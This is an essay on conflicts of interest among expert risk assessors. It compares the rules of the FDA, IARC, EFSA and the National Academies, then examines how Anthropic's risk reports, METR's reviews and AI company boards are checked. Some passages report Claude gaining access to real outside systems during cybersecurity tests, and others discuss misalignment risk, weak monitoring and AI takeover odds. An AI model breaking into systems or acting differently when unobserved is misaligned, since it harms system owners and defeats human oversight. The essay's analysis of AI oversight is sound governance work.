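The table compares how four bodies would treat an expert who owns $100,000 of shares in a company that their work affects.

| Body | Usual consequence | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | Recusal from the meeting | A published waiver |
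| National Academies | Exclusion from the committee | Nobody suitable without a conflict is available |
| IARC | No part in the evaluation | None, though she may attend in a limited role |
| EFSA | Exclusion from panels | None, though she may present evidence |

Exclusion can reduce financial conflicts. According to PharmaVoice, an analysis in the medical journal JAMA found that the rate of conflicts fell from nearly 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024 on the US government's main vaccine committee, and from 11 percent to zero on the FDA's vaccine committee. These figures don't measure the quality of the committees' advice. Someone without financial conflicts can still judge evidence poorly, and more recently critics have accused some new members of FDA committees of holding fringe scientific views and breaking transparency rules.

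### Balancing opinions

Expert bodies usually treat strong opinions differently from financial interests. Under the IPCC's 2016 policy (IPCC 2018, the Chinese text), a conflict of interest exists only if someone could gain directly and materially from a report. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict, and the IPCC tries to balance such opinions by choosing authors with differing views. The Academies also accept a scientist with firm views if she is open to changing her mind, and they may add members with contrasting views. The scientist must also disclose anything she has published or said in public over the past five years that takes a position on a central issue.

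Balancing the views on a panel is a reasonable way to handle status and professional identity, because excluding everyone with a reputation to protect would leave few experts. But it gives much power to whoever chooses the members. Suppose insiders put a risk at 1 percent and critics put it at 20 percent. The average estimate would be about 6 percent on a panel of three insiders and one critic, and about 15 percent on a panel of one insider and three critics, even though each panel includes both views.

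Attempts to balance a committee can also fail. On an Academies committee that reviewed plans for a nuclear waste site in the northeastern United States, 13 members had done work for companies that produced or disposed of nuclear waste, and only three had done work for communities, states or groups that opposed nuclear facilities. Some members tried to add critics of the industry, but others objected to almost every candidate and the membership stayed the same. The committee still found serious errors in the plans and unanimously condemned them. Its members had the data and could check the calculations, which may have mattered more than who they had worked for.

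A few rules deal with pride directly. EFSA treats reviewing one's own papers, data or studies as a conflict of interest, even when the scientist has no money at stake. At IARC, someone who was not involved in a study must draft or review its summary. These rules sacrifice little expertise because they exclude a scientist from judging one piece of evidence and let her judge the rest.

### Separating assessors from promoters

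Even an agency without shareholders can have a stake in a technology if its job is to promote it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that promotion had weakened its attention to safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

EFSA separates risk assessment from decisions as well as from promotion. It advises on how dangerous a product is, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow. EFSA normally doesn't treat work for a public institution as a conflict of interest. But it bars an official who managed a risk within the past two years from assessing that same risk, presumably because she might defend her earlier decisions. The IPCC likewise tells its authors not to act for a government in approving text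 they helped write.

Universities and public institutes can have a stake of their own, although the exemption for public work is based on the assumption that they don't. Academics can gain influence and research funding if a regulator adopts the methods they specialize in, as the recent survey on behavioral tests of chemicals illustrates.

Paying for an assessment can also give the sponsor influence over it. The Academies let a sponsor's employee serve on the study's committee only if she brings unique expertise or perspective and takes no part in her employer's decisions about the subject. Scientists at government laboratories can often meet these conditions, but senior officials who make policy usually can't.

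I know of no good comparison of similar agencies with and without this kind of separation. The case for separation rests mostly on history and on the fact that it removes an obvious motive. It doesn't prevent an industry from influencing its regulator, for example by hiring the regulator's staff.

### What strict rules cost

The main objection to strict exclusion is that it shuts out the people who know most. In 2008 around 30 percent of the FDA's more than 600 advisory committee seats were vacant, and many people thought its conflict rules made seats harder to fill, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote* (2008). An independent review concluded that committees without conflicts would be slow and expensive to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields (The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible,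 FDA Review Says*). The FDA commissioned that review and had an interest in keeping its conflict-of-interest waivers.

EFSA made a similar argument against critics who wanted stricter rules. It estimated that it would have lost roughly twice as much expertise under one proposal as under the two-year waiting period, according to *We want to get rid of conflict of interests* by Greens/EFA, a group of parties in the European Parliament. Greens/EFA also cites a count by the campaign organization Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 46 percent of EFSA's panel members had financial conflicts. Those members had passed EFSA's own checks, so the campaigners must have used a broader definition. The number of conflicts found and the expertise lost by excluding people who have them both depend on how a conflict is defined.

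IARC's recent meetings suggest that a field with many independent scientists can keep experts with conflicts out of its evaluations and lose little expertise. IARC lets an expert with a conflict attend as an "invited specialist" if it can't find a comparable expert without one. The specialist can't chair the meeting, write about the cancer data or join in the evaluation (IARC's *Volume 125*). IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants* (2026) for a June 2026 meeting on three chemicals used to soften plastics includes 23 members and no invited specialists. The list for a March 2026 meeting on three other chemicals had none either (IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants*, 2025).

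The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's US trade association, thinks something was lost. It complains that IARC only lets experts from outside academia and research institutes take part as observers. This overstates the rule, since the members listed for June included staff of Luxembourg's health ministry and California's environmental agency. But IARC did keep industry scientists out of the evaluation, and some of them may know unpublished details about how companies make and use the chemicals. The question is whether a panel can get that knowledge without letting those scientists help decide.

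### Witnesses without a vote

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) can consult people with conflicts of interest as "hearing experts", who may present information and answer questions but can't vote or help discuss or write the panel's conclusions. EFSA publishes hearing experts' interests but doesn't screen them, because the role is so limited.

IARC gives observers less freedom. Under the guidelines it updated in March 2026, they may speak only if the chair invites them, and never during the evaluation. They may not sit with the experts, even at lunch, or offer them a drink. Four people with links to companies or trade associations in the plastics business were due to observe the June meeting. One worked for ExxonMobil's biomedical research company, and the American Chemistry Council was paying another's travel costs. IARC published these ties beforehand.

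A panel can call insiders as witnesses for any risk, because doing so doesn't require questions with known answers. But witnesses choose what to reveal, and a company could send someone who knows only the favorable results. IARC reduces this problem by accepting unpublished studies only if enough information is public for others to check their quality and see whether the company left out unwelcome results. If AI panels adopted the same rule, they would disregard a company's statement that its model had passed an internal test until outsiders could examine the test.

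Companies can also get around the rules for committee members by supporting witnesses. The FDA encourages public speakers to disclose their financial interests but doesn't require it. Members of the public gave 137 presentations at the 17 FDA meetings. In 109 of them, the speaker made a statement about financial interests, and most said they had none. Three studies of other FDA committees found that companies had given financial support to some public speakers or their organizations, often by covering travel and lodging. A committee may hear moving testimony from patients without knowing how a company selected them.

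### Weighting experts by accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a way of combining experts' estimates that tests their accuracy and ignores their motives. Each expert answers the questions the panel cares about and a set of test questions from the same field. The organizers know the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For every question, an expert gives three numbers: a low figure she thinks has a 5 percent chance of being too high, a middle figure she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high figure she thinks has a 5 percent chance of being too low.

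These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the truth should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that someone who did would miss these targets by at least as much as she has, by chance:

score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s/p))

Here N is the number of test questions, p is the expected share of answers in each range, s is the actual share, and Σ means summing over the four ranges. χ² is a standard statistical distribution, with three degrees of freedom in this case.

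Suppose two experts each answer ten questions about how much damage past accidents caused.

| Expert | Truth below low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Truth above high figure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.006 |

Ben underestimated the damage so badly that the true figure was above his high estimate in four cases. An expert's weight is her accuracy score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so nobody can get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. If Ann's and Ben's ranges are equally narrow, Ann's estimates will count about 140 times as much as Ben's. If the organizers give no weight to accuracy scores below 0.05, as is often the case, Ben's estimates won't count at all.

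The method performs well where organizers can use it. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies, repeatedly using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the results. Weighting experts by accuracy beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies. A company employee could keep her place on such a panel by being accurate, which answers the objection that strict rules waste her knowledge.

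Testing experts requires questions that have known answers and resemble the ones that matter. A panel could test AI experts on how often models fail particular safety tests or how much damage recorded incidents caused, but not on catastrophes that have never happened. An expert's stake might also bias her answers only where her employer has something to lose, and a good score on neutral questions would then hide that bias. Some of the test questions should therefore have answers that embarrassed the company.

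### Opponents who design a study together

Scientists who disagree can also run an adversarial collaboration, in which they plan a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder toward goals they helped to set. With Edwin Locke as a mediator, they designed a series of experiments to find out why (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988). Much of the disagreement arose because Latham had given people reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had stated hers curtly. Assigned goals that came with a reason worked about as well as goals people had helped to set.

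This approach uses each side's bias to check the other's. A researcher who wants a model to look safe will spot flaws in a test that exaggerates danger, and her opponent will spot flaws in one that hides it. Both also have to say, before the test is run, which result would count against them, which makes that result harder to explain away. Unlike Cooke's method, this approach doesn't need questions with known answers, but it does need a result that both sides can obtain in a reasonable time and are willing to accept.

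Researchers who agree on a study's design may still disagree about what the results mean. When Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) ran joint experiments on a common error in judging probabilities, Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted some of the results differently, but the published study showed exactly where they differed. People who disagree about AI risk couldn't settle the chance of human extinction with an experiment, but they could test a narrower claim that their estimates depend on, such as whether a model behaves worse when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

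## Who judges the risks of AI systems, and what keeps their interests in check?

Frontier AI companies mostly judge the risks of their own models. Their staff test each model and write the assessment, their executives decide whether to release the model, and outsiders usually learn the reasons afterwards. A few outside evaluators now see some of the internal evidence, and governments have set up scientific panels on AI, but neither the evaluators nor the panels can stop a release.

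### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Company specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

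The people with the final say at Anthropic have some of the largest stakes in the company. Dario Amodei is a co-founder, and so are the first two people to serve as Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. One of its four authors was Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, according to Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. The FDA's rules for advisory committees count a spouse's shares as a member's own, so without a waiver they would exclude Karnofsky, both Amodeis and any co-founder serving as Responsible Scaling Officer.

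Despite these stakes, Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low" in its second full report, published on August 14, 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186 pages. This was the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to sensitive systems might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. It would have had little reason to volunteer this if it only wanted to look safe.

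Anthropic has been less candid elsewhere. In a letter to Congress, it said that incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the quotation from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Its explanation had some basis, since an error had connected the models to the internet after they were told they were in a simulation. But a model's behavior under a false belief can still be evidence about its goals, and the company chose the explanation that made its product look better.

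Some employees can act as a check. At least 200 receive the unredacted report, and any of them can object if the public version leaves out something important. Most of them presumably own shares, but they have much less at stake than the founders. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's exit agreements could have had that effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude owns no shares, but its review is not independent because Anthropic trained it.

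### What METR could and could not see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behavior. On October 20, 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August conclusions about misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

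A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, each more capable model weakens the reassurance. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they treated each successful flight as proof that the seals were sound.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on the evidence that Anthropic's staff had chosen to include. That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, possibly for good reasons, such as not showing attackers where its defenses were weak. The examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

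Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some of its methodology and otherwise made only minor wording changes and clarifications. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that the veto was not meant to suppress criticism. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may still write more gently, and outsiders cannot compare the published review with the one METR would have written without it.

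The review also came late, after the company had already taken the risk that outsiders were judging. It covered models as of July 15 but appeared 97 days after that date and 67 days after the report. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days when its policy requires a full external review, but the policy did not require one here.

METR had far better access for its next investigation, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

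Such thresholds leave plenty of room for wishful thinking. Under Anthropic's policy, one sign of "dramatic acceleration" is AI progress at twice the rate expected without much help from AI, with automated research as a plausible cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR put the recent rate at about twice the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so an honest analyst could put Anthropic on either side of it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, took her colleagues' findings to mean that the company had already crossed it.

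Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Once it concludes that one has, it must commission a full external review of any report whose public version leaves out important evidence. An executive who dislikes outside scrutiny therefore has a reason to read a rate of 2 as 1.9, which falls below the threshold.

Better access also brought more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could acknowledge the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered, but readers have to trust its judgment about the rest. That takes a lot of trust, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

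Outside review has changed what Anthropic does. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Preparing for outside review has helped too. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff gathering records for METR in August discovered a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The first search probably missed the fourth case by accident, but nobody checked for missing records until Anthropic was preparing to show them to an outsider.

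### How independent METR is

Donors fund METR's work. In 2025 it said it had accepted no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free access to models and computing credits. It therefore depends on the companies more for access than for money, and could not do its most important work without that access.

Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for external reviewers bar the reviewing organization, the people who conduct the review, and anyone above them in the organization from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success are also unsuitable. Anthropic's staff are about to give away a great deal of money. A reviewing organization that received Anthropic shares as a donation would break the rule on financial interests until it sold them, but a cash donation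 from an Anthropic employee apparently would not break it.

The rules on personal ties are looser. They exclude family members, romantic partners and housemates, but not friends, former colleagues or people who share an office. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that the standards for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

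Friendship did not stop METR from calling the August analysis inadequate. Its finding on acceleration also surprised its team, which, according to thezvi, had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. Like other safety organizations, METR would matter less if the risk were small, which makes its judgment that the risk was low more credible. But its need for access gives it a reason to judge the risk low, and an outsider cannot tell which incentive is stronger.

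Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

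Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. One evaluator in that tier, the nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filter in this area for eleven months, which makes it a poor area in which to let the company decide whether the public sees a review.

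Security specialists were divided about the arrangement with METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so each evaluator would have to follow the work of about 880 people. Krell expects the evaluators to spend most of their time reading and to miss whatever they don't get to. They would have this problem even if all six were impartial.

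Publishing evidence would make the evaluators' interests matter less. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to judge difficult scientific questions themselves. Readers could then see more easily which evaluators are good, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra was writing personally, but her employer, METR, has a stake in how people judge evaluators. Her proposal would also expose METR to more criticism, though, and METR's November assessment falls well short of her standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

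### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also decides for itself which of its risk thresholds a model has reached. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Companies evidently don't always rate their models just below a threshold. But OpenAI still released the model, with stronger safeguards, so it had less to lose by acknowledging the "Critical" rating than if that rating had ruled out a release.

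David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lay more in their culture than in particular rules. According to thezvi, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, so this criticism does not depend on the most alarming forecasts. Having a candid author write the reports also does not guarantee that a company will be cautious, because Robinson could describe a model's faults but other people decided what to do about them.

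Google DeepMind leaves similar decisions to internal bodies. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework names several Google councils that may review its plans for a dangerous model. Their members have less money at stake in any one model than Anthropic's founders do, but they still answer to an employer that wants to compete. Internal councils also publish little that would let outsiders judge how they handle that pressure.

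Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Assessing several companies at once gives each one less influence over the evaluator. If one withdraws, METR can still examine the others, and readers can ask why that company left.

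OpenAI has also promised to admit outside evaluators on terms like Anthropic's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. That concern is reasonable, because evidence of how dangerous a model is can also reveal how to build one.

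### Trustees and directors

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so they are the obvious people to check those who do. According to Anthropic, since April 29, 2026 they have been able to request an external review of a risk report, and the company needs their approval for the reviewers it selects. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trustees had not requested a review of the August report. They also receive a report only after the chief executive has approved it, so they can argue against the decision but not help make it.

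The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the rules, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the February revision broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and that the new policy relies on trusting the company. Anthropic argues in its defense that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Its financial interest in continuing gives it a reason to believe this. A body without shares in the company should make that judgment, but at present the trust is only consulted.

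A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. On paper, the committee has more power over a particular release than Anthropic's trust does.

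However, the foundation is a large shareholder. It received about 26 percent of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring, a holding then worth around $130 billion. If halting a release lowered the company's value by 10 percent from that level, the foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Like the pledges of Anthropic's founders, the foundation's charitable purpose does not remove its financial interest.

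Holding such a position has not silenced one member of the committee, Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots and joined the foundation's board after leading safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lectures published by the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano (2026), speaking for himself, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He said that developers should probably slow down now.

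Christiano also still advises the government agency and leads the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a team. He holds several roles because few people have the expertise. With so much overlap, a company's overseers, its evaluators and the government's advisers may share friends and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

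### Cash instead of equity

A company could give cash instead of shares to the employees who assess risk. A tester who owned no shares would lose nothing directly if her report delayed a model. When existing staff join a safety team, the company could replace their equity with a diversified fund and bar them from buying company stock. This would cost little compared with the total payroll, because it would apply only to the people who run the tests and write the reports.

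There is a serious objection. An evaluator who gives up money by raising an alarm shows that she means it, while one paid in cash can raise an alarm for nothing. Suppose that two evaluators each examine 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones. The one with equity raises fewer alarms of either kind, because alarms cost her money. (All the figures are invented.)

| Evaluator's pay | Alarms about dangerous models | Alarms about safe models | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that no alarm means safe |
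|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 85 | 10 | 89% | 86% |
| Equity | 40 | 2 | 95% | 62% |

The objection is correct that an alarm from the evaluator with equity is more credible. But she misses 60 dangerous models, compared with 15 for the evaluator paid in cash. Credibility matters most when someone has to persuade strangers without showing them the evidence, as Jacob Coxon had to when he resigned. Managers inside a company can look at the test results themselves, so whether the evaluator raises an alarm matters more than how credible the alarm is.

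Paying evaluators in cash would not remove every stake they have. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers leaned toward their clients even when they were paid a fixed fee. An evaluator paid in cash still wants to keep her job and the respect of colleagues whose shares would fall. It would help more if someone other than the managers responsible for the launch decided her pay and promotion.

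Joe Carlsmith planned to accept Anthropic's equity despite his worries about its effect on him. He helps design Claude's character and doesn't certify that models are safe, so the case for refusing equity was weaker for him than for someone who writes risk reports. If he had refused it, he would also still have held shares in other companies that gain from AI. A rule for evaluators that covered only their employer's stock would likewise miss any shares they held in such companies.

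### Professors, panels and advisers

University researchers are the usual alternative to company staff, but many have received industry funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received some from large technology companies. NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, began requiring authors to disclose their funding and competing interests in 2020. As in medicine, readers learn from these disclosures that a conflict exists, but not how far to discount the paper. Researchers may also depend on companies for access to models and computing power, which a list of grants does not show.

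The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, limits companies' influence mainly by giving them a minor role. Bengio and the writers decide what it says, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The first full edition, published in January 2025, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the reviewers of drafts. They could correct errors and argue for changes but had no vote, much like the hearing experts at the European Food Safety Authority.

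The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Under the founding resolution, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution excludes UN employees but not AI company employees. The limit on affiliations stops any one company from dominating the panel, but ten companies with two members each could fill half of it.

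The EU has the strictest rule of the three. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises regulators and can alert them to dangerous models. Article 68 requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also publish a declaration of interests, and the EU's AI Office must manage any conflicts. The rule excludes the staff of frontier AI companies, who know about unreleased models, so the panel depends on what companies are willing or legally obliged to reveal.

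Advisers to governments can have large investments in the industry they help to regulate. In 2025 the White House waived the usual ban on handling matters that affect one's own finances for David Sacks, the venture capitalist who opposes Amodei's proposals. That November, The New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. A spokesperson replied that Sacks had followed the rules and the government's ethics office had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others. Even if every waiver was proper, someone with hundreds of such investments gains when AI companies as a group do well.

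### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

Amodei's November proposals would legally require outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies. In September he had compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges objects that this comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic selected METR and could end the agreement. Experts also told Reuters that they doubted evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews.

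A law could take that choice away from the companies, depending on its details. The FRONTIER Act calls for licensed assessors, but the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to have a license, The Next Web reported in October 2026. If a law required no license or other test of independence, a company could comply by hiring whichever qualified evaluator was easiest to please, and evaluators who wanted more work would have an incentive to be lenient.

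A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' incentives can affect what they report. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors reported 7 percent of plants as breaking the limit for one kind of air pollution, when 59 percent did. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants began to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show which one had the largest effect.

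AI companies could pay into a similar fund. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue contributed 0.1 percent of it, the fund would receive $50 million a year, enough for 100 evaluators at $500,000 each. Banks already finance some of their supervisors through fees that they cannot withhold when they dislike a finding.

Assigning the evaluators at random would be harder. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own. A lottery among two or three groups, whose staff may know one another and the people they assess, would add little independence. Repeating measurements is more practical because a second team can rerun a safety test, although it cannot rerun a judgment about whether a model would behave differently outside the test.

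Someone would also have to run the fund and decide who qualifies. A government agency is the natural choice, but governments want their countries' companies to lead, and some of the officials and advisers who would write the rules have money in AI.
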